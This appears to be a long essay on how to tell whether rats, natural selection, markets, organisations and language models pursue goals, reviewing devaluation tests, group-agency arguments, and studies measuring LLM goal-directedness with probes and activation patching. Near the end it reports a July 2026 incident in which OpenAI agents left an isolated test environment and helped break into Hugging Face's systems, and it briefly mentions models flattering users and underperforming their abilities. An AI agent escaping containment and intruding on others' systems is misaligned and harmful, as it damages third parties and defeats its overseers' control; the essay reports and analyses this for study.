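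A slightly more complex learner could pass the test without imagining the lever press or planning anything. Suppose it stores how much food each press brings on average, say 0.1 pellets, and separately stores what a pellet is worth. It scores pressing by multiplying the two. If a pellet is worth 10, the score is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If illness lowers the pellet's worth to −5, the score falls at once to −0.5, and the learner stops pressing.

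This forecast could be called a belief, though a limited one, since it is information about what pressing produces and guides the action together with how much the learner values the result. Suppose pressing opens a door to a room with food, and the rat discovers on a separate visit that the room is now empty. A rat that can work through the steps would stop pressing, but a learner with only a stored forecast would continue until it found the room empty after a press.

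An animal following a fixed rule could also pass if it had been through the test often enough. After many rounds of spoiled food, a rat might learn to stop pressing the lever whenever it had recently been ill, without knowing what the lever produced. Adams and Dickinson's comparison with the free food guards against this, because both groups had been ill. In general, a pass is better evidence if the animal has never faced that combination of events before.

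Habits may not be the same as model-free learning, though researchers often equate the two. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, people who relied more on model-free learning in a separate measure were more likely to stay sensitive to devaluation, the opposite of what we would expect if the two were the same.

Okasha thinks the belief criterion is too strict in any case, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn that its action has stopped working. He would accept as evidence behaviour so flexible and complex that no other explanation was feasible. One candidate is the piping plover, a small shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its chicks, and adjusts the performance to where the predator is and how it moves. He admits that this standard is vaguer, and the *Portia* spider seemed to meet it until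 somebody found the rule behind its behaviour.

Heyes and Dickinson reply to such proposals that a bee may well have something like a map in its head, but we can't know that it is a map *for the bee* unless the bee acts in ways that would make sense if the map were accurate. That is a good reason to insist on behavioural tests, though they aren't conclusive, since Block's lookup machine could pass them all. But experimenters can also intervene inside the animal, as Killcross and Coutureau did, and researchers have begun to do something comparable with AI systems.

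## Evolution, markets and organisations

Natural selection, the market for apples and government departments bring about some outcomes so regularly that people say they have goals. An experimenter can put a rat off its food and see whether it still presses the lever. Nobody can run this test on natural selection or the apple market, and it would be hard to run on a government department, but several of the other tests still apply.

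### Organisms as agents, and natural selection as one

Biologists often explain a behaviour by saying what the animal wants. Worker honeybees, for example, are said to eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha treats "want" as a metaphor for what the behaviour evolved to achieve, since a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for the word to apply literally.

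As Veit (2021) explains in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Okasha's 2018 book distinguishes two uses of the metaphor of agency. One treats an organism as an agent whose goal is to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha thinks the first use is often justified and the second mostly does harm.

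His condition for treating an organism as an agent is *unity of purpose*, which means that its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. The condition matters because a goal, unlike a function, belongs to the whole organism rather than to one of its traits. If the traits work against each other, the organism as a whole may have no goal.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome whose genes destroy all sperm carrying a Y. This leaves the males with far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly, but the trait spread because it helps the X chromosome. Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life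 cycle. The ant's foraging helps the ant survive, while its climbing helps the fluke, so no single goal explains both behaviours.

Okasha thinks conflicts between an organism's genes are limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. Most of an animal's genes therefore benefit from the same things most of the time, and treating the animal as an agent captures a real pattern.

It is less clear how much unity an organism needs to count as an agent. Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that if a single gene working against the rest disqualified an organism, hardly any would qualify, and that people remain agents despite much inner conflict. Birch (2019), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, doubts that unity is enough, since all the parts of a watch serve one purpose but nobody thinks of a watch as an agent. He suggests that organisms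 are different because they also behave flexibly, and so face something like choices.

Natural selection does worse as a candidate. According to Birch, Okasha's reasons are that it isn't goal-directed and that it doesn't reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions. An example that Birch takes from the economist Arthur Robson shows how it can fail to maximise the obvious one. Suppose two types of organism live for one year each:

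- *A-types* all have nine offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the average is five.
- *B-types* have either eight offspring or one, but chance decides this separately for each of them. About half do well every year, so the average is always about 4.5.

An organism that wanted as many offspring as possible would choose to be an A-type, because A-types can expect more offspring than B-types. But the B-types take over. Over one good year and one bad year, the A-types multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 and the B-types by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. After five good years and five bad ones, one A-type would have about 59,000 descendants and one B-type about 3.4 million.

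The fly counts against the idea that the goal of natural selection is long-run growth. Males with the sperm-killing chromosome father only daughters, so in principle the chromosome could spread until the population ran out of males. The claim that natural selection aims at whatever spreads avoids this problem, but it would be true whatever happened.

Natural selection also has nothing like a belief about means. Dennett thought that we can fully understand natural selection only from the intentional stance. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that physics alone would miss the pattern, but objects that the beliefs Dennett attributes to Mother Nature explain nothing, since she simply does what she "desires". Unlike a person who accepts a worse year now to save for a house, natural selection can't favour a gene now for being useful in a thousand generations.

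### A price that returns to 20

Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds, buyers in a town want 120 − 2*p* crates of apples a week and growers offer 4*p*. The two amounts are equal when 120 − 2*p* = 4*p*, so the price settles at £20 and growers sell 80 crates a week.

| Price | Crates offered | Crates wanted | Crates wanted after demand rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| £20 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
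| £25 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

If a false rumour of frost pushes the price up to £25, growers have 30 unsold crates and cut their prices. If a rumour of a glut pushes it down to £15, buyers are 30 crates short and offer more. Either way the price returns to £20, so the market shows persistence, and an observer might conclude that its goal is to keep the price there.

Then a cider factory opens, and demand rises to 150 − 2*p*. Demand now equals supply when 150 − 2*p* = 4*p*, so the price settles at £25. It does not return to £20, so the goal of keeping the price at £20 no longer fits the market's behaviour. The goal "clear the market", meaning match the amount buyers want to the amount growers offer, fits both before and after the change.

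People often say that markets make everyone as well off as possible. The example so far fits that goal too, because the price that clears the market also gives buyers and growers the largest total gain. To tell the two goals apart, suppose that demand returns to its original level and that growing each crate does £6 of damage to the neighbours' water. Counting that damage, the total gain is largest at 72 crates, where the last buyer would pay £24, which is £6 more than the last crate costs to grow. But neither buyers nor growers pay for the damage, so they still trade 80 crates.

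So "clear the market" is the best of the three descriptions, but it isn't clearly a goal. Nobody in the town is trying to match supply to demand. Growers want a higher price and buyers a lower one, and the match results from how they pursue those prices. The mechanism is also about as short to describe as the goal: growers with unsold apples cut their prices, and buyers who can't get any offer more. We can also predict more from the mechanism. If the council forbids prices above £20 after the factory opens, we can work out from the mechanism that there will be a lasting shortage of 30 crates, whereas from the goal we can conclude only that the market has failed to clear.

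Some markets contain a representation of the outcome. When a stock exchange opens, a program may collect all the orders and calculate the price at which the most shares can change hands. That is closer to having a goal, though the program needn't have desires. An observer who saw only the prices couldn't distinguish this market from one where supply and demand match without such a calculation.

### When a group accepts what every member rejects

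Unlike a market, an organisation has people who can decide things on its behalf. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, so a company's goals are not just the goals of its members, or of most of them.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a company that its employees own. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Three employees hold the following views:

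| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each employee's own views are consistent. If the employees vote on the final question, the company turns down the protection by three votes to none, while holding three views that together imply it should accept. If they vote on the three reasons and the company derives its decision from the results, it gives up the pay rise, although every employee thinks it shouldn't. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' majority on every question, or it can keep its views consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

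A group could tolerate the inconsistency for a while, but its earlier decisions commit it on later questions. A company that told its insurer in March that the wiring was dangerous can't easily say in June that there is nothing to fix. Pettit thinks groups with a purpose therefore tend to make their views consistent as a group, which he calls *collectivising reason*. If the employees do this, someone who knew only what each of them thought about the protection would wrongly predict that the company wouldn't buy it.

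Members can also manipulate such a procedure. Employee A doesn't want to lose the rise, so he might say that the danger isn't serious. The company would then turn down the protection, and its official view would be that the wiring is safe, although two of its three employees think it isn't. To explain this view we need to know A's motive, which we would miss if we treated the company as a single reasoner.

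Other critics question how far the argument applies to real groups. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) deny that the argument's axioms are naturally read as descriptions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested whether a court has a mind of its own. If it did, premises that the court stated but only a minority of its judges supported should carry as much weight in later cases as reasons that a majority supported. The study found no such gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members.

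Even if List and Pettit are right, their argument shows only that a group's views can differ from its members' views. For rational pursuit, the group also has to represent an end, have beliefs about how to reach it, and act because of both. Pettit's examples of groups with no organisation, such as the pedestrians on a street, don't qualify. A company could qualify if its board sets a target, receives reports on progress, and changes its plans when they show poor progress. But the target and the reports have to affect what the company does. A company that has "safety first" on its website but never consults it when making decisions represents an end that it doesn't pursue.

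Organisations sometimes face a version of the devaluation test. Suppose a charity hands out mosquito nets, and a cheap malaria vaccine then makes them pointless. If the trustees read the evidence and stop buying nets, the charity was probably handing them out to prevent malaria. If it carries on because the warehouse is full and the staff know how to do it, handing out nets had become something like a habit.

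### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), the British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car broke down in new ways before anyone had fixed the first fault. The company may have seen this as a way to avoid tying up money in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He concluded that observers impute purposes to systems.

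Read literally, the maxim removes the difference between realising an outcome and pursuing it, so no system could ever fail. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked it in April 2025 with examples such as a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients. He defended his objections in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (POSIWID is the maxim's acronym). Suppose the hospital is heading for a cure rate of 70%. If its purpose were to cure 66%, it should welcome a plan to lower the rate by getting one of its doctors to start drinking again, but anyone who proposed this would lose their job. We can therefore predict what the hospital will do by assuming that it aims to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming that it aims to cure 66%.

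Alexander also objects that people can't use the maxim to tell which of a system's many effects is its purpose, so they choose the one they like least. Some say the purpose of American criminal justice is to oppress black people. Others, who think it lets criminals off too lightly, say its purpose is to get people murdered. The maxim also can't be used to decide where a system ends. Alexander says that in San Francisco, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others stop the police from forcing anyone into them. Each group mostly does what it says it does, but the conflict between them prolongs homelessness. Treating them all as one system for preserving homelessness would make the situation harder to understand.

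Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, accepts that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" fails when a task is simply hard, as curing cancer is. He defends it for cases where a system's own structure produces the result. A civil service's stated purpose may be to bring about rapid change, but if it rewards caution and slowness, he thinks its behaviour is a better guide to its purpose. He adds that only individuals have goals, and that founders, leaders and staff usually have different ones, so we can't simply infer a system's purpose from theirs.

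This dispute is partly about the word "purpose". Alexander uses it to mean a goal, while Reddy uses it to mean what a system is for, which is closer to a function. But Reddy's test has a problem under either meaning. A house with a badly laid drain floods because of its structure, and a better drain would stop the flooding, but the house isn't for flooding. A system's structure can cause a result without anything in the system maintaining that result.

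The maxim is more useful as a way of raising questions. The Open University's *Purposeful and purposive behaviour*, a page from a course on systems thinking, suggests asking what we might learn by thinking of a prison as a system for training criminals. Somebody who asks this might notice who shares a cell with whom. The page also reports the systems theorist Peter Checkland's distinction between *purposeful* behaviour, which is willed, and *purposive* behaviour, to which an observer can attribute a purpose. Beer's maxim can show only that behaviour is purposive. An observer can attribute the purpose of training criminals to the prison whatever its governor is trying to do.

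An observer of an organisation also has evidence that a rat can't provide. Alexander gives the example of President Biden's ban on sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. If we knew only about the ban, we might think he wanted to slow Chinese AI, or to save the Chinese from bad chips. We can dismiss the second explanation because we know what his officials said, who lobbied them, and what people in their position were worried about. Officials sometimes lie, so such evidence can mislead, but it would be odd to ignore it.

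### Side effects, tolerated results and incentives

An organisation can keep producing a result without anybody wanting it. Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of the people who replied to Alexander, suggested asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. This separates some of the possible reasons why a bus company's emissions continue:

| Why the emissions continue | The company is offered a free way to cut them | An outsider cuts them |
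|---|---|---|
| They are a side effect that nobody has considered | It accepts | They stay down |
| The managers tolerate them | It accepts, but has turned down costly ways | They stay down |
| Its incentives maintain them | It finds reasons to refuse | They creep back up |
| Somebody wants them | It refuses | They creep back up |

A company can be to blame for a result it tolerates but doesn't aim for. One of Alexander's readers passed on a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat. His neighbour tells him that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Feeding the coyotes isn't the man's goal, since he would be delighted if they left, but he knows they will eat the next cat too.

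If the city repaid the company's fuel costs plus 10%, the company would earn more by burning more diesel, and this incentive could maintain the emissions. If the city then paid for lessons in fuel-efficient driving, the managers might let the lessons lapse, and emissions would go back up. This could happen without anyone planning it. If depots that burn more fuel get bigger budgets, their habits may spread, much as a gene does.

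This case fits Beer's maxim best, because the system compensates for a disturbance. But the managers want money, and the city can check this by letting the company keep whatever it saves on fuel. If emissions then fall, the contract was keeping them up. Alexander imagines a city department whose whole mission is to emit carbon dioxide, and that department would keep looking for more things to burn even under a new contract.

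Sargeant's question assumes that somebody can answer for the whole organisation. Alexander asks what we should say about a charity whose board, staff and donors would all be happy to help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, but whose chief executive would not. If the charity's actions are a compromise between these people, Sargeant's question may have no single answer, and we would do better to ask what each of them wants and who can overrule whom.

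## Measuring goal pursuit in language models

Researchers can give a language model, a program trained to continue text, the same task thousands of times, which they could never do with a charity or a market. But when the model does badly, they still have to find out whether it lacked the ability to do the task or had the ability and did not fully use it.

Many measures of goal-directedness don't distinguish lacking a goal from lacking the ability to pursue it. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for example, a mouse scores low if it doesn't want the cheese, but also if it can't smell it.

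### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured what each model could do before they judged how hard it tried. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

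A model that performs as well as it is able to scores 1, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's ability.

The models stacked blocks in a simulated world by typing commands. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four readings halves this error, so a model that took enough readings could identify the two tallest blocks fairly reliably.

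Everitt and colleagues asked a model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder who made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.35 cm, the model's score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring could build lower towers and still score 1, because its simulated builder would make larger errors too.

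There were three other tasks:

- Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, which means thinking through the combinations.
- Plan two such towers and then build them, although one action in five may go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia keep appearing.
- Do the same without knowing the heights beforehand.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, did not, and built a poor pair of towers.

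Losing track in a long conversation was not the main reason the models underperformed. The researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original, and the models generally did better this way than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

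The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. It reflects more than skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan but no better than the others when it also had to make the plan.

The method has a circularity because it also estimates ability from behaviour. A model that takes three readings of the single block when it could have taken thirty will look less able than it is, which will raise its score on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. This seems reasonable, but a model that fell equally short of its ability on every task could score 1.

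A low score can also have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, which would give a model a reason to stop measuring. Or the model may be trying but find it hard to do several things at once, like someone who drives well and talks well but drives badly while talking. The researchers found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the whole task, so confusion is a less likely explanation, but difficulty doing several things at once remains possible.

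### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and what happens inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and a goal square. They asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

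The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, some open and some close to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. The CoinRun agent would have failed this kind of test, since it ran right wherever the coin was.

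In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Then the researchers removed the door, so the key was no longer needed. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The detours towards the key are weak evidence that the model had acquired a second goal of collecting keys. In this setting, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, so the detours made up only about 2% of all moves. The baseline for the 75% is also well above zero, because in open space a random move brings the model closer to any given square about half the time.

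A third setting offered two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model indifferent to the key would do so in about 50%. With roughly 100 runs, this difference is unlikely to be chance. But the model might have favoured some of these routes even without the key, and the paper doesn't report how often it took them in matching grids that had no key. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but that difference could easily be chance.

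Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learnt to associate keys with progress in games. But in all three settings, they explained in the prompt how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door. A simpler explanation may be that the model fetched the key when there was no door because it was following these instructions too closely. Someone could test this by leaving the instructions out, or by replacing the key with an object that has no use in games.

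Arghal and colleagues also tried larger models in a harder version, in which fog hides each square until the model comes within three squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned turning back. GPT-5.1-Thinking, which the researchers describe as a frontier model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. These tests were informal, and the researchers left the foggy grids out of their main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or weren't pursuing the goal. Everitt and colleagues' method might help distinguish the two. One could first ask a model only to list the dead ends it has seen, and then check whether it uses that knowledge when it has to find a way out.

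### A map in the activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from these activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what was on a square, given its coordinates and the activations from just before the model began to reason.

On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, classified 39.1% of squares correctly. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, classified 75.7% correctly. The researchers conclude that the model encodes a rough map in a non-linear form.

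The figure of 75.7% is less impressive than it looks. Someone who had never seen the model could guess that every edge square is a wall and every other square is open. If walls do run all round the edge, as in the prompt's example, and every square counts equally, this guess would be right for about 98% of the squares in an open grid and about 72% in a standard maze.

But that guess would never find the model's position or the goal, while the probe came close to both. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guesses were less than two steps off on average, whereas always guessing the centre would be about 6.5 steps off if the goals were spread evenly. This is much better evidence that the activations contain a rough map.

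After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from about 75% to 60%. But a different probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning. Predicting further ahead was harder, and the best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%. Someone who knew that the goal was up and to the right, and tossed a coin between those two directions for each move, could get all five right about 3% of the time. That is a stronger comparison than guessing among all four directions, which would succeed only 0.1% of the time.

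### Does the map explain the mistakes?

If the model's internal map wrongly places the goal on its left, going left is sensible. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by working out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They infer that a substantial share of the failures comes from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

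To judge this, we need to know what share chance would give. Suppose the decoded map were unrelated to what the model believed. In open space, the goal usually lies diagonally from the model, so two of the four moves lead towards it, and slightly under half of all moves would count as right. In a maze with only one route, one move in four would count as right. Chance would therefore give between 25% and 50%, depending on the walls. The probe was also poor at finding walls, which would tend to make the decoded grid more open than the real one and raise this figure.

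| Wall density | Moves that were wrong | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The share is far above chance when there are few walls, but in the three rows with more walls it falls within the range that an unrelated map could produce. Those three rows contain about four fifths of the mistakes, assuming equal numbers of moves at each density.

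This comparison may be too harsh, because the decoded maps resembled the real grids. On a perfectly accurate map, every mistake would still be a mistake, so a nearly accurate map should make fewer of them correct than a random map would. Even 37.4% might therefore be above chance. A proper control would shift the decoded positions by random amounts, as large as the probe's usual errors, and count how many mistakes become correct. Arghal and colleagues give a chance baseline for predicting moves but not for this result.

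There is a further difficulty, which appears when we ask the question the other way round. Working back from the averages for the largest grids gives roughly the following for every 1,000 moves:

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the real grid | 657 | 130 |
| Wrong on the real grid | 128 | 85 |

The model made 128 moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, and 130 for which the reverse was true. The 128 moves don't show that the model was acting on the decoded map, because the 130 are equally good evidence that it wasn't. On the smallest grids, the counts were 13 and 85.

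Arghal and colleagues attribute the moves that don't fit the decoded map to blurring in the positions the probe recovers. They are probably right, but blurring could also have created the fit for some of the 128 moves that do match the map. If the decoded map is wrong, the model may have had a false belief or the probe may have decoded a true one incorrectly, and we can't tell which from these figures.

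To allow for the blurring, the researchers also considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the model and for the goal. More moves then counted as correct than on the real grid. But a move seems to count if it suits any of these positions, in which case adding positions can only raise the figure.

Suppose the goal is two squares to the model's right in open space, and the five candidates are the goal square and its four neighbours. Going right brings the model closer to all five. Going up brings it closer to the square above the goal, and going down brings it closer to the square below. Every move except left therefore counts as rational. If there are also ten candidates for the model's own position, even going left might count.

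A fairer test would weight each candidate by its probability, find the best move overall, and measure how often the model made it. A vague map would then score no higher for fitting many different moves.

### Copying activations from one run to another

The model might have an accurate map without using it to choose its moves, just as Larry wanted cream soda when he went to the barber but didn't go for that reason. To find out whether the map affects the moves, Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching*, copying activations from one run into another to see whether the behaviour changes.

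The researchers used pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in where the model or the goal was, so that no move was right in both. A network processes text in a series of layers. The researchers tested three layers one at a time, and copying a layer's activations from one grid to the other changed the move in 0 of 456 runs. Copying every layer at once always changed the move if they did it at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In other pairs, where the same move was right in both grids, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure doesn't seem to disrupt the model in general.

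Copying every layer's activations at the text of the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, and copying them just before the answer is much like giving it the other answer, so neither test shows that the map the probe found in one middle layer guides the moves. The failures with single layers don't show that the map has no such role, because the model could still get the original information from the unchanged layers. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread across layers, and they describe the causal link as an open challenge. Nobody has yet changed what GPT-OSS-20B pursues by editing its activations, as researchers did with the maze-solving network.

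### Can a probe find a goal?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had earlier tried to train a general detector of goal-directedness. One way to generate a policy is to pick it at random. Another is to invent a reward function that rewards only a few situations, then pick a policy that is nearly the best for it. They measured a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it was to come from the second method than the first, and trained a classifier to estimate this. In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which policies chosen to fit a reward function did less often.

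They then tried something similar with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Some copies were trained further on every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of maths solutions, and others on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier learnt to use activations to tell such copies apart. On copies trained with a different set of problems, it gave the highest scores to those trained on one token, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

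The classifier had therefore learnt something that carried over to new data, but it isn't clear that this was goal-directedness. In a simulated world, a system with few rewards has to plan ahead to reach them, but it isn't obvious why training a model on one random word of a maths solution would make it plan.

Rajcic and Søgaard, whose own classifier couldn't tell small networks apart by their weights, object to any attempt to read goals from a system's internals. A single system may have several mechanisms that serve the same goal, so a detector trained on some of them may miss the others. They also cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked the animal's progress through a task. Such a mouse might reach the goal without representing it.

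Their other objection is that a goal can depend on facts outside the system. A mouse may have learnt to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, so a probe would find "yellow" and not "cheese". For the mouse, one could reply that its goal is just something yellow, and test that by offering it a lemon. That reply doesn't work for their example of an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star. She is also travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows it, and no experiment could separate the two destinations because they are the same planet.

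Arghal and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because they trained their probes on one model and looked for particular facts about a grid. This is closer to what Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends. He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as believing or desiring that something is so. The main challenge he sets is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. For the model in the grid, one moment in the log might read:

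- It believes that the goal is in the third column.
- It wants to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.
- It intends to go up.

Arghal and colleagues' probes could fill in the first line roughly and the third somewhat better, but not the second. A model can represent where the goal square is without aiming to reach it, since a model instructed to avoid that square would need to represent its position just as much.

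The experimenters could use a version of the devaluation test to look for the missing desire. They could leave the grid as it is but tell the model that the square is now worthless or dangerous. If the model turns away from the square while the decoded map stays the same, any other change in its activations is a candidate for the desire. They could then copy that change into another run to see whether it also makes the model turn away.

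### Interpreting ChatGPT from the outside

Some philosophers think we can say what a model wants without finding a desire inside it. According to *interpretationism*, a view close to Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise the possibility that language models meet this standard, after defending the idea that they only pass on human content, as a printing press does. A model can use a new name for a new thing, which is a problem for that idea. The name's meaning would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

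Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). To answer their question, an interpretationist has to compare how well different possible desires explain ChatGPT's behaviour. Suppose a user says he is proud of his business plan, which contains an arithmetic error, and asks for comments.

| If ChatGPT wanted to ... | it would probably ... |
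|---|---|
| continue the text as a typical document would | sometimes go on to write the user's next message |
| please the user | praise the plan and leave the error alone |
| help the user | point out the error |

One reply wouldn't show which desire ChatGPT has, since somebody who wants to please may also point out an error if he thinks the user will be grateful. The interpretationist would need many cases in which the desires lead to different replies, such as one where the user has said that he hates criticism. If ChatGPT flattered people about their poems but corrected them about their medicines, it would be hard to describe its behaviour with one simple desire.

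Instructions make it harder to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour. If a user asks ChatGPT to play a villain, it may write that it wants to rule the world. A desire to do what the user asks explains both this statement and ChatGPT's helpful comments on a business plan better than a desire for power would. But this desire has so little content of its own that most of the explanation comes from the prompt.

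All of ChatGPT's behaviour would fit the hypothesis that it wants to be unhelpful but always defeats its own aim, just as the saver's behaviour would fit a hatred of houses. The interpretationist therefore also needs something like charity to rule out such readings. Looking inside the model may help as well. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

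### Do consistent answers show values?

One could also ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices fitted a utility function fairly well, and better in larger models. They take this as evidence that models develop value systems of their own.

Such consistency is more surprising when there are more outcomes. Three outcomes give three pairs and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Six of these fit some ranking, so a model that answered at random would look consistent 75% of the time. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a ranking only about once in 10 million times, so consistent answers on that scale must come from some rule.

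A model can choose consistently by following a rule that has nothing to do with values. For example, it could always choose the outcome that comes first in the alphabet. It could also always choose the first option it reads, which would look consistent if the experimenters listed the outcomes in a fixed order. Experimenters can rule out these explanations by rewording the outcomes and reversing the order within each pair. They should also let the model answer that it has no preference, because a model forced to choose will seem to prefer something even if it is indifferent.

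A ranking that survives all this depends on what the outcomes are, but the model may still be repeating a ranking common in its training text, as a bookseller can say which novels most customers prefer without liking any of them. The larger dispute is about what else a model needs in order to have a value. For an interpretationist, it matters whether the ranking also explains what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

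Suppose a model says that it would rather prevent malaria than save an opera house. Experimenters could then give it a fund to manage, with instructions that mention both causes and let it decide how to divide the money. If it splits the money evenly, its stated preference predicts little beyond its answers to questionnaires. If it gives most of the money to malaria, and keeps doing so when that means extra work, an interpretationist would have good reason to say that it has the preference. Someone who thinks that a desire must also produce the action in the right way would still want to know what in the model led to that division.

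## Judging what an AI agent was trying to do after an incident

Someone investigating an incident has only one sequence of events to examine, and nobody designed it to distinguish between possible goals. An experimenter who gives a model a fund to manage can choose the causes, write the instructions and repeat the test a thousand times.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could issue commands and keep working for hours or days. They should have stayed in an isolated environment, but hundreds of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is what everybody noticed, but the agents were trying to break in only as a means to something else, as a saver makes a deposit in order to build up savings. It is harder to tell what the agents were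 trying to achieve by breaking in.

### Answers or the scorer?

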